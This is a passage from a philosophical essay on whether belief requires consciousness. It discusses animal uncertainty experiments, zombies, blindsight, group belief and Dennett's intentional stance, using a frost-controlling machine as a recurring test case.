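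Frankish's definition of superbelief raises a further difficulty. To have the superbelief that the crackers contain monosodium glutamate is to have the basic belief that one has committed oneself to using this as a premise. The basic belief is needed because people can't reason from a commitment they have completely lost track of. If every belief were an explicit commitment, the shopper's belief that she had made the commitment would be another commitment, which she would also have to keep track of, and so on without end.

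A defender can stop the regress by saying that the shopper's memory contains the information that she made the commitment, without her endorsing it. This seems a fair answer, but it means that endorsement always depends on unendorsed states that register how things are and combine with people's goals. Anyone who restricts "belief" to endorsed propositions has to accept that people also act and reason on many things they don't, in this sense, believe.

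### Animals that decline to answer

Sellars thought that people can also have an impression without endorsing it. In his example, John works in a tie shop that installs electric lights, and he finds that ties he calls green often turn out to be blue in daylight. He is still inclined to call them green, but he learns to say "It looks green". As Brandom explains it, John has the same response as someone who says "It is green", but without committing himself to the claim. Animals can't say how something looks, but experimenters have given some of them a way to decline to answer.

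In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which a bottlenose dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz, so some were easy to tell from the high one and others almost impossible. The dolphin could also press a third paddle to skip the trial and move on to an easy one. It mostly answered when the tone was easy and skipped most often when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz, where its answers were least reliable. On these difficult trials, it also hesitated and swam towards the paddles more slowly.

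Two years later, Smith's group gave rhesus monkeys a visual version, in which they had to judge whether a box on a screen contained 2,950 lit dots or fewer. The monkeys also skipped mainly the hard trials. People who took the same test did too, and said they skipped when they felt unsure.

In 2001, Robert Hampton tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture, and the test, after a delay, was to pick it out from four. On two thirds of the trials, the monkeys could decide before the test whether to take it, and on the rest they had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and skipping the test earned a food pellet, which they liked less. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also skipped more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture at the start.

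One interpretation is that these animals represent their own uncertainty. The dolphin would then be doing something like what John does, because it would have an impression of the tone and treat that impression as unreliable. If so, a creature could withhold endorsement from an impression without playing any language game, and it would be hard to deny that it could also endorse one.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that the animals needn't represent their own minds. On his account, the dolphin's beliefs are all about tones, paddles and rewards, and its beliefs and desires can be strong or weak. When a tone is near the border, the dolphin only weakly believes that it is the high tone and only weakly believes that it is a lower one. Neither answer seems likely to bring a reward, so the dolphin is more strongly drawn to the third paddle.

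A modified version of the frost controller shows that this explanation works. Suppose the controller can pay 10 to have a neighbour find out for certain whether frost is coming, and then heat only if it is. If p is the probability of frost, the expected cost of asking is 10 + 30p. Heating without asking costs 30, and leaving the heater off without asking has an expected cost of 100p. Asking is therefore cheapest when p is between 1/7 and 2/3 (roughly 0.14 and 0.67).

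| Signals so far | Probability of frost | Cost of asking | Cost of heating | Cost of leaving heater off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cold | 0.03 | 11 | 30 | 3 | Leave off |
| Cold | 0.43 | 23 | 30 | 43 | Ask |
| Cold, cold | 0.69 | 31 | 30 | 69 | Heat |

The controller refers the decision to someone else when the evidence is unclear and decides alone when it is clearer. Its only stored probability is about frost, and nothing in it represents its own uncertainty.

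Hampton's experiment is harder to explain this way, because the monkeys had to choose before the four pictures appeared, when they didn't yet face a difficult choice. Carruthers can say that a weak memory makes the test less attractive, just as a borderline tone makes both paddles less attractive. In a further experiment, published by Smith and colleagues in 2006, monkeys received their rewards and penalties only after every four trials, and out of order. One monkey still skipped the hardest trials, so it probably had not just learned to avoid particular displays that had led to penalties. But this doesn't count against Carruthers, since the monkey's beliefs about a borderline display would be weak no matter when the rewards arrived.

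So the experiments haven't shown that animals can withhold endorsement. Neither interpretation supports premise 2, because both attribute beliefs to the animals, and the first adds beliefs about their own minds. A defender of the premise would have to replace Carruthers's weak beliefs with information of varying strength. This replacement is possible because the adapted controller can produce the same pattern of answering and declining with only a stored probability. For the same reason, the pattern alone can't show that the dolphin or the monkeys believe anything.

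## The case that belief requires consciousness

Premise 3 is that an entity without consciousness can't state or endorse anything, even if it produces the right words. Neither Davidson nor Brandom gives a reason to accept this. Some philosophers argue more broadly that belief itself requires experience, whether or not the believer has a language. If they are right, a dog may well have beliefs, but a zombie and the frost controller have none.

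This view has a strong and a weak version. According to the strong version, every belief is conscious or could become so. According to the weak version, only a creature capable of consciousness can have beliefs, though some of its beliefs may never be able to become conscious. Suppose a woman has a belief about her father that no amount of reflection or therapy could bring to mind. She would be a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one, since she is conscious of many other things. The strong version entails the weak one, and the weak one is enough to imply that the controller has no beliefs.

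### Searle on aspects

John Searle's argument, from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), begins with the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle calls the way a mental state presents its object its "aspectual shape". Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis*, outline the argument briefly. With its steps filled in, it runs:

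- A1. Every mental state that is about something presents it under some aspect.
- A2. Only consciousness can explain how a state comes to have an aspect.
- A3. So an unconscious state has an aspect only if it could become conscious.
- A4. So a state that could never become conscious isn't a mental state, and can't be a belief.

The conclusion is Searle's "connection principle", which in effect extends the strong claim to all mental states that are about something. Under this principle, Kai still believes while asleep that garden snails are hermaphrodites, because he can bring this to mind when he wakes.

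A2 is the doubtful step, because a creature's behaviour and internal organisation also seem able to explain aspects. Fido regards his owner differently when the man wears a motorcycle helmet. A security system could do something similar by keeping separate files on a man's face and his car, and opening the gate only when it recognises the face.

Searle can reply that such facts are not enough, because nothing the system does settles whether the first file is about the man, his face or a pattern of light and dark. Lois, by contrast, doesn't have to study her own behaviour to know whom she has in mind. This is plausible for her conscious thoughts, but it is harder to apply to her beliefs when she is asleep. She then has no experience to give them an aspect, only a brain that could produce one later. Searle has to say that this capacity is enough, much as the liquid in a sealed bottle is poison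 because of what it would do to a drinker. But the security system has unexercised capacities too. To exclude them, he must insist that only a capacity for conscious thought can fix an aspect, which is what A2 was supposed to establish.

### Worley on persons and their subsystems

Something in a reader's brain registers the intensity of light at each point on her retina, but she has no beliefs about those intensities. She does believe that there is a page in front of her. Worley (1997), in *Belief and consciousness*, argues from this kind of contrast:

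- W1. To attribute beliefs to a subject, we must distinguish what the subject represents from what only its subsystems represent.
- W2. We can't draw that distinction without referring to phenomenal consciousness.
- W3. So we shouldn't attribute beliefs to subjects that have no phenomenal consciousness.

Worley applies the conclusion to zombies and to the computers of her day. To support W2, she argues that neither functionalism nor Dennett's theory of patterns in behaviour can account for belief without consciousness.

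The natural objection is that we can draw the distinction by what the information does in the whole system. The light intensities feed a few visual processes. The information about the page can contribute to almost anything the reader does, such as turning it, describing it or working out who left it there. Rosa used a similar contrast to separate a system's own uncertainty from a number stored in one of its parts, and he set consciousness aside. Even a zombie's information would be divided this way, and the zombie would say that there is a page in front of it and that it has no idea about the light intensities.

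A defender of Worley can answer that this only divides up a mechanism. In a town's water supply, one pressure reading may affect a single valve while another affects the whole network, and nobody concludes that the network has a point of view. That is true, but the water supply lacks much that the zombie has, so the comparison doesn't show that experience is what's missing. A defender of W2 needs an independent reason to think that availability to the whole system isn't enough.

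Worley's conclusion is the weak claim, since it is about which subjects can have beliefs. It doesn't imply that a conscious person could bring each of her beliefs to mind.

### Smithies on justification

Smithies, who links belief to a feeling of conviction, gives a more detailed account of what separates a person's beliefs from the other information in her brain. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which summarises a chapter of his 2019 book, sets out this account using Stich's category of subdoxastic states, the states below the level of belief.

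One of Stich's examples is knowledge of grammar. English speakers can hear that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not, but few could state the rule. Suppose their brains nevertheless represent it. A speaker who reads a bad textbook may come to believe that the rule is false. Her new belief conflicts with something her brain represents, but she isn't being irrational, as she would be if she believed both the rule and its negation.

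- J1. Beliefs are subject to norms of justification and consistency, and subdoxastic states are not.
- J2. Some further difference between the two must explain this.
- J3. The difference is that someone who believes that p is disposed to judge consciously that p when she considers the question, while a subdoxastic state gives her no such disposition.
- J4. A zombie makes no conscious judgements, so none of its states are subject to these norms, and none are beliefs.

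Smithies calls the zombie's substitutes "z-liefs". If J3 is right, it supports the strong claim, because it applies to each belief separately.

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies extends the account to degrees of belief, which he treats as dispositions to feel more or less confident. A zombie version of Amina would talk about her lottery ticket just as she does, but it would have no credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose. The frost controller's 0.43 wouldn't be a credence either, because the controller feels nothing. Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and keenly interested in the local weather, but have no disposition to behave in any way. On Smithies's account, they can still have beliefs about the weather, because they can make conscious judgements about it.

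Stich instead distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states without mentioning consciousness. On his account, beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, and subdoxastic states are largely cut off from them. Smithies tests this account with two cases of a linguist who believes that if a certain principle of grammar holds, Chomsky is mistaken. In the first, she would consciously judge that the principle holds, but she isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. That seems irrational, so Smithies counts her isolated state as a belief. In the second, her brain's representation of the principle leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she wouldn't judge that the principle holds if she considered it. Smithies finds this irrational too, because she isn't justified in drawing the conclusion, and he infers that she doesn't believe the principle.

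His verdict on the first case is convincing, but the second has another explanation. Perhaps the linguist believes the principle and draws the right conclusion from it, but doesn't recognise that she believes it. Smithies also argues against this explanation. He holds that a belief can justify other beliefs only if it also justifies the believer in thinking that she has it. Otherwise, she could be justified in believing something like "The principle holds, and I have no justification for believing that it does", which he considers impossible. An opponent could say that she might have good reason to believe each half of that sentence without having good reason to believe the whole. Similarly, Amina has good reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but no reason to believe that they all will.

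J4 also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a zombie doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose chart records an allergy to it. Her colleagues would tell her that the chart gave her every reason to think the drug was dangerous, and she would agree, apologise and check more carefully next time. If Smithies is right, she had no belief that anyone could criticise as unjustified. He can explain our reaction by saying that we naturally treat her as one of us, but the criticism seems to serve every purpose it would serve with a conscious doctor.

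### Taking something to be true

Overgaard and Salice developed their own argument against the view that a group can literally have beliefs without any group consciousness. Philip Pettit, who holds that view, thinks a group can have attitudes that none of its members has. For example, three growers run an orchard together and agree that frost will come if the sky is clear, the wind is light and the air is dry, and not otherwise. Each grower doubts a different one of these conditions, so each expects a mild night. When they vote on the conditions one at a time, each condition passes by two votes to one. The group therefore announces frost and orders the heaters turned on, although none of the growers believes that frost is coming.

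The argument against the board's having a belief is this:

- E1. To believe that p is to take p to be true.
- E2. Anyone who takes p to be true is disposed, in the right conditions, to judge consciously that p.
- E3. Only a subject with experience can judge anything consciously.
- E4. So only a subject with experience can believe anything.

The right conditions include being awake, considering the question and not being confused or self-deceived. Overgaard and Salice call taking something to be true "endorsement". They don't require believers to answer for what they take to be true or to put it into words, and they find it plausible that animals and infants have wordless thoughts. The fuller endorsement in premise 2 includes taking the proposition to be true, so if E2 and E3 hold, premise 3 follows as well. But the argument would then exclude the controller without relying on language.

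Overgaard and Salice argue for E2 partly by elimination. They conclude that a disposition to judge consciously that p is the best remaining explanation of what it is to take p to be true, because the other candidates can also be found in someone who doesn't believe p. Someone who supposes p for the sake of argument represents the world as if p, and she may be ready to draw conclusions from it. A person can also be ready to act as if p without believing it. In an example from William Alston, a military commander who doesn't know where the enemy is assumes that they have taken a nearby hill and gives his orders accordingly. He may act just as a believer would, but he has no settled view. Overgaard and Salice also find it close to incoherent to say that someone takes p to be true if it would never seem true to her, however carefully she considered it. They compare this to claiming that a woman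 likes the taste of chilli although she isn't disposed to enjoy it.

However, Overgaard and Salice consider the alternatives one at a time, and a functionalist would combine them. The commander would send a scout to check the hill if he could spare one, and he will drop his assumption when the battle is over. Someone who believed that the enemy held the hill would do neither. They could imagine a commander who never checks and never drops the assumption, whatever the situation, but then it would be much less obvious that he doesn't believe it.

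The comparison with chilli is also less persuasive for groups. When a board considers whether frost is coming, it puts the question on the agenda, votes, and answers "yes". Margaret Gilbert, another defender of group belief, thinks collective beliefs may differ from individual ones, so we shouldn't expect them to meet the same conditions. Overgaard and Salice reply that whatever is enough for belief in a group should also be enough in a person, unless there is a relevant difference between them. If acting in certain ways is enough for the board, then the commander believes the enemy has the hill. If a state only has to have effects and connect with other states, then ordinary English speakers believe rules of grammar they have never heard of.

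This reply works against anyone who sets the standard for group belief that low. A defender of the board could set a higher standard, such as reaching a verdict, defending it and relying on it across many decisions. The board might meet that standard, but the commander's assumption and the grammatical rule would not.

The orchard board's members can judge consciously, but that doesn't let the board consciously judge that frost is coming, since no member makes that judgment. Overgaard and Salice add that even if tiny people inside Jack's head consciously judged something, this wouldn't make it Jack's belief.

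Another objection to E3 is that the "conscious" in "conscious judgement" means only that the information is available for use, which Ned Block calls access consciousness. Christian List, who has defended group agency with Pettit, thinks that groups can have access consciousness without having experiences. Overgaard and Salice answer that information can be available without coming to mind. In their example, Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole, and this information is available to him while he looks in the fridge for a beer, but he isn't conscious of penguins at that moment. Adding a second state that represents his belief wouldn't make him conscious of them if that state were also merely available, so they conclude that the missing element is experience.

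But actual use is another candidate. When the controller uses its frost estimate to decide whether to heat, the estimate is in use, not just available. Something similar could happen in Jack's brain when he answers a question about penguins, and showing that availability falls short of use doesn't show that use requires experience. Overgaard and Salice admit that they haven't shown experience to be the only possibility, and they leave it to their opponents to propose another. They also point out that Block himself doubts that a creature without any experience could have access consciousness. He may be right that we shouldn't call such a creature conscious in any sense, but it might still be able to do everything that access allows people to do.

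### Whether all content comes from experience

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality believe that all intentionality, meaning being about something, derives from experience. If they are right, a state without any connection to experience couldn't be about anything, and each of these arguments would be stronger. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici gives the example of a visual experience that represents a blue triangle just by having a certain bluish, triangular character. Even a brain in a vat, with no interesting causal connection to the outside world, would seem to represent things in this way if it had such experiences.

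The view would also explain why it is hard to say what a machine's states are about. The device that counts cold nights, for example, had two consistent interpretations. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality can say that the device's states have no content of their own, so neither interpretation is correct. The frost controller's number wouldn't be about frost either, except to the people who use it, and the weak claim would follow immediately.

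But standing beliefs are a problem for this view. Kai has no experience in dreamless sleep, so on this view it is unclear how he can have a belief about snails then.

Crane, in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, holds that beliefs are never conscious, because a belief has to persist when attention moves elsewhere if it is to guide action and planning. A conscious episode ends when the person's attention shifts or they fall asleep. When someone recalls something they believe, they have a conscious thought with the same content as the belief, but the belief itself stays unconscious. Crane notes that people often speak of occurrent belief but never of occurrent knowledge.

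In *Conscious Belief*, Pitt (2016) accepts that beliefs would have no experiential character if they were unconscious dispositions, as Crane holds, but thinks this creates a problem for Crane. Crane is sympathetic to the idea that conscious thoughts get their content from experience. If they do, an unconscious belief can't share that content. Pitt says Crane must give up this idea, deny that thoughts and beliefs can have the same content, or stop treating beliefs as unconscious dispositions. Pitt recommends the last. On his own view, believing happens in experience, and a dreamless sleeper is only disposed to believe. Similarly, we can truly say that a sleeping woman sings well, although she isn't singing. A computer's hard drive likewise contains no pictures, only what the machine needs to produce them on a screen.

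Pitt admits that people have a strong intuition that sleepers keep their beliefs. His comparison with singing explains why saying so sounds right. It also implies that most of what we say about people's beliefs is really about their dispositions, including almost everything we say to explain their behaviour. A critic may wonder why those dispositions don't count as beliefs.

In *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, Coleman (2022) tries to keep both unconscious belief and the link between content and experience. He thinks content depends on mental qualities, such as the blueness in an experience of blue, but that these qualities can exist when nobody is aware of them, just as the frames of an old film keep their colours when the projector is off. Searle objected that unconscious qualities would commit us to dualism, because an unconscious brain contains only neurophysiological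 processes. Coleman replies that Searle takes conscious experience to be a neurophysiological process too, and never explains why such processes couldn't also realise unconscious qualities.

Coleman's solution gives Kai's sleeping brain the materials for a genuine belief, but it weakens the case that belief requires consciousness. If unconscious qualities are enough for content, a belief that could never become conscious seems possible. A creature might even have such qualities without ever being aware of any of them.

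For Mendelovici, the sleeping Kai believes that snails are hermaphrodites because he would accept this as his own view if he entertained it. In her terms, he ascribes the content to himself, much as a reader assigns a moral to a whole story rather than to any one sentence. People therefore create their own beliefs by ascribing them to themselves. The frost controller can't do this, because a content can be ascribed only if it appears in experience or is picked out by another content that does. Non-conscious systems can have only what she calls "trait-beliefs" and similar states. A trait-belief is a set of dispositions, perhaps the same ones that Schwitzgebel identifies with belief, and it need not represent anything.

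| | Does Kai believe it in dreamless sleep? | Must every belief be conscious or able to become so? |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Yes | No belief is ever conscious, but its content can come to mind |
| Pitt | No, he is only disposed to believe it | Yes, because believing is itself an experience |
| Coleman | He can, through unconscious mental qualities | Apparently not |
| Mendelovici | Yes, because he would accept it as his own | Roughly, because he must be able to entertain and accept it |

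These philosophers disagree about an ordinary sleeping person even though they share, or at least find attractive, the idea that content comes from experience. Dretske's account, on which a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, avoids this problem because Kai's stored state has the right function whether he is awake or asleep. The drawback is that the account also implies that a magnet in a bacterium has a state that is about something.

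### Beliefs that people deny

Christopher Peacocke described an academic on a hiring committee who sincerely says that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but keeps marking down candidates with foreign degrees when she votes. Many people would say that she believes foreign degrees are inferior. If she does believe this, but would never consciously judge it to be true, the strong claim is false.

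Smithies offers two explanations of her case. She may be disposed to judge the degrees equal in a committee room and unequal in a bar, in which case she has inconsistent beliefs. If she wouldn't judge them unequal in any setting, she doesn't believe they are unequal, though in many respects she acts as if she did. Her beliefs may be well supported, and her fault is that she doesn't act on them. Mendelovici would similarly say that someone with an unacknowledged bias may have only a trait-belief.

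In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne opposes what he calls "intellectualism", the view that when people's speech and behaviour conflict, they believe what they say. The view appeals partly because beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only linguistic and conscious processes seem sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. The academic's voting counts against this reasoning. She may apply her low opinion of foreign degrees to universities she has never heard of, and find a different weakness in each application to justify it. This takes more intelligence than a reflex does, even if she never notices the pattern.

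Repressed beliefs, if there are any, raise the same difficulty. Overgaard and Salice suggest that repression may work like packing inside a fragile glass, which stops the glass from breaking but doesn't make it less fragile. A woman who has repressed the belief that her father was cruel could keep her disposition to judge that he was, while something prevents her from exercising it. Alternatively, repression may remove the disposition whenever she starts to think about him. In that case, Overgaard and Salice say, she stops believing he was cruel for as long as the disposition is gone. This is consistent, but it means that her belief vanishes whenever she thinks about him and returns when she stops, even if she avoids his house the whole time.

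### Blindsight

People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they can't see anything in part of their visual field, but they can often answer questions about what is there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient known as D.B., who had lost sight in half of his visual field after surgery. When they asked him to guess, he could point to lights in the blind area with some accuracy and tell an X from an O well above chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

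In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked another patient, G.Y., to say whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field and then bet a smaller or larger sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, but he chose the larger stake on only about half of the trials he got right. If he stood to win as much as he could lose, any credence above one half would have made the larger stake the better bet. His bets therefore suggest that he was less confident than his accuracy justified, though he may also have disliked the risk of losing more.

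Patients don't usually act on this information unless someone prompts them. A thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Walking may be an exception. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that T.N., who was blind across his whole visual field after two strokes, walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, although nobody had told him there was anything to avoid.

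Researchers also disagree about whether these patients lack all visual experience. G.Y. sometimes reports a vague awareness of something moving quickly. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, and that patients say they see nothing because their experience is too faint or strange for them to call it seeing. Other researchers think at least some of the patients' correct answers come from information they don't experience.

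Even if those researchers are right, it doesn't follow that D.B. unconsciously believes there is an X in front of him. Overgaard and Salice note that a real patient can use the information only in limited ways, mainly to choose between answers that an experimenter offers. A functionalist can therefore agree with Smithies that it isn't a belief. Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has no visual experience of the X but simply knows that it is there, and can use this knowledge freely in reasoning and action. He also cited a real patient who regarded himself as blind but could read words in a small part of his visual field. Such people are much better candidates for belief, but they don't count against the strong claim, because they lack only the visual experience and can still consciously think that there is an X, or that the word is "door".

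In a discussion below his summary, Smithies says that a patient who has learned that his guesses are reliable can reason that he is inclined to guess "X" and his guesses are usually right, so there is probably an X. Smithies thinks that this inference fully explains the patient's knowledge, and that the unconscious perception therefore justifies nothing. A reader, Jonathan Najenson, objects that the perception may provide evidence once the patient has learned to trust it. On either account, the patient ends up with a belief that he can consciously consider.

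These experiments cannot test the weak claim, because everyone with blindsight is conscious of many other things. Testing it would require a subject with the super-blindsighter's abilities but no experience at all.

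## The case that belief requires no consciousness

People attribute beliefs mainly to explain what others do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. The explanation works equally well whatever she feels on the way. Functionalists take explanations like this as a guide to what belief is, and their argument runs:

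- F1. A state is a belief if perception and inference produce it in the usual ways and it combines with desires to produce action.
- F2. A state can have these causes and effects even if the entity that has it has no experience.
- F3. So an entity without experience can have beliefs.

F1 defines a belief by what it does, much as we define a hard drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hard drive can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, because what makes it a hard drive is how it responds to a computer. Smithies would also require a disposition to judge consciously that p. Functionalists can reply that this requirement explains nothing about Sydney's walk, because she would still end up at the fridge if she could lose her experience while every other cause stayed in place.

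F2 needs its own support, because functionalists can't establish it by leaving experience off their list. An advertisement for a wine taster may not mention a sense of smell, but the job still requires one. The best support for F2 comes from machines. The frost controller takes in information, revises its estimate and acts on the result. These steps don't need experience, since arithmetic explains each one. The controller lacks other steps, such as drawing varied conclusions from one piece of information, but nobody has shown that those need experience.

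The encyclopedia also describes an alien called Rudolfo who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. This counts against the view that belief requires a humanlike brain. It is weaker evidence against the view that belief requires consciousness, since most readers will assume that Rudolfo enjoys football and is therefore conscious.

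Many functionalists also explain pain by its causes and effects. If they are right about pain and every other experience, then anything that functions exactly as a human does is conscious, and zombies are impossible. A non-conscious believer would then have to function differently from a human, with states that have the causes and effects of belief but none that have those of pain or any other experience.

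### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the object's materials and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object will work as designed. This is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires the physical stance.

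The third is the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act rationally on both. Dennett suggests starting with the assumption that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion.

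Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent can better predict the computer's move by asking which move would be best. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random guess will be right one time in 30. If only six or so of those moves are reasonable, and the computer always plays one of them, an opponent who can identify the six will guess right about one time in six. Today's programs are so much stronger than any human that people playing against them often can't tell which moves are best, but can still predict who will win.

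Dennett pointed out that people can predict a computer's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, whether or not it is conscious. In 1971 he claimed only that this method worked for prediction, and he didn't mind if people called what they ascribed "Intentional whatnots". But he insisted that the computer must have its information in a stronger sense than storing it. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English doesn't have its information in that sense, because he can't use it to decide anything.

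Ten years later Dennett went further, saying that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably and extensively predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". That seems to make belief depend on the observer. Robert Nozick had asked him to imagine Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and who would have no more need to attribute beliefs to humans than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat.

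Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't notice this have missed a pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. He predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and can't understand how the human did it.

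In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used a simpler example from the Game of Life, in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. One group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises gliders can predict part of the grid without applying the rules to each cell. A glider consists only of cells, but observers don't invent it.

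If beliefs are patterns of this kind, they no more require experience than gliders do. But an opponent can accept that the pattern is real and deny that it is belief. A measles rash is also a real pattern, and a doctor can predict a good deal from it, but measles is the infection that causes the rash. Dennett needs a reason to think that belief is the pattern itself rather than whatever causes it. His best reason is probably that when people ask what someone believes, they usually want to know what she will do and say, and they can predict that from the pattern.

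### Too many believers

Dennett considers an absurd consequence of his view. We could correctly predict that the lectern in his lecture room won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He rules the lectern out because everyone already knew it wouldn't move and chose the beliefs to fit. But ascribing beliefs and desires does give some useful predictions about clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". If usefulness were enough, many things would count as believers.

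A thermostat is harder to exclude from the class of believers. Engineers can deal with one without the intentional stance, but Dennett thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, so he treats the thermostat as an extreme case. It seems at first to have about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. He warns against taking these beliefs to be about rooms or temperatures, because the same device could regulate the depth of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

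Dennett then imagines improving it. It gets an eye to spot shivering people, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any other job, and its states become more definitely about heat and this room. He sees "no magic moment" at which it becomes a believer. The frost controller is near the beginning of this series, because its chip could just as well look for fraudulent bank payments. A controller that could also examine buds, order fuel and learn from the grower's complaints would be further along.

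The example appeals to functionalists mainly because experience isn't on the list of improvements. However, people would also more readily suspect the improved thermostat of having experiences. A reader who becomes more willing to attribute beliefs to it may be responding to its richer connections with the world or to her growing suspicion that it feels something. We can't tell which from the example, because it changes both at once.

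Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a different test, the unity condition, which requires an explanation by belief and desire to unite cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and probably no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. They are united by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat fails the test because the same mechanism closes the switch every time. The frost controller also fails, because comparing two costs explains all its heating. Fans, sprinklers and a telephone would give it more varied ways to protect the blossom, but an engineer might still explain its use of them all by one program.

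In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose behaviour is sophisticated but whose workings are trivial. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The machine couldn't exist in practice because it would have to store too many conversations. If a person could choose among 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, about ten billion for every atom in the Earth.

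A frost controller of this type would be easy to build. With up to four signals a night, there are 31 possible sequences of "cold" and "not cold", including the case of no signal, and a table could list "on" or "off" for each. It would do exactly what the original controller does. If the climate warms so that frost comes on one night in twenty instead of one in five, an engineer can update the original controller by changing one number, but she has to correct five entries in the table, because no single entry represents how likely frost is.

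This difference matters to a functionalist because in F1 a belief is a state that contributes to many actions in combination with other states, and the table has no such state. So functionalists can agree with Block without mentioning experience. Someone who judges only by behaviour has more trouble agreeing, since Block's machine would pass any test of conversation short enough for its table. Dennett thinks that the need to behave well enough in the real world severely limits what can be inside a believer. A designer who tries to prepare a separate response for every situation soon runs out of space. This is a good reason to expect that actual believers won't be lookup tables, but it leaves open whether an impossibly large table would have beliefs.

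Schwitzgebel imagines a figure of solid balsa wood that would always act and react like someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, though he doesn't suggest that this is physically possible. It would refuse to wear them, and say why when asked. If belief depends entirely on actual and potential outward behaviour, the figure has this belief. Functionalists who require interacting inner states can deny that it does, as can Fodor, who requires sentences in a language of thought.

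| Possible requirement | Thermostat | Block's machine | Balsa-wood figure | Frost controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing beliefs helps to predict it | Barely | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| It learns from experience of the world | No | No | No, though it may act as if it did | No |
| Its states combine in inference | No | No | No | Only in estimating frost |
| An inner state stands for what it believes | Perhaps one | No | No | Perhaps one |

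("Experience" in the second row means only past interactions with the world.) Each of these requirements counts to some extent against the controller having beliefs, and none is stated in terms of consciousness, so a functionalist can deny that the controller believes anything without appealing to consciousness.

Schwitzgebel doubts that inner structure should matter so much. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but an inner structure so unusual that philosophers say he only "schmelieves" it. People would want a word for what they share, and that word would be more useful than "belief", especially for describing new acquaintances whose inner structure nobody has examined. This is a strong argument against requiring a particular kind of brain, but Schwitzgebel doesn't extend it to beings without experience, because he thinks people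 also care about what others inwardly think and feel.

### What a zombie thinks about the shop

A zombie has the same inner workings as its human twin, unlike the balsa figure or Block's machine. Suppose the twins live in matching towns, and each sets out for the shop but turns back when a neighbour says it has closed early. In both cases, a brain state caused by seeing the opening hours explains the walk, and a new state caused by the neighbour's remark explains the return. The twins also have the same history of learning the word "open" from other speakers, so the zombie meets even Davidson's requirement of interaction with a shared world.

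The sentence "It thinks the shop is open" therefore seems true of the zombie, at least until someone mentions that the zombie has no experience. The sentence explains what the zombie does, supports the right predictions, and would be false if the zombie had read the sign correctly and stayed at home. Smithies would replace "thinks" with his word for the zombie's substitute states, but the change would be of no practical use to the neighbour.

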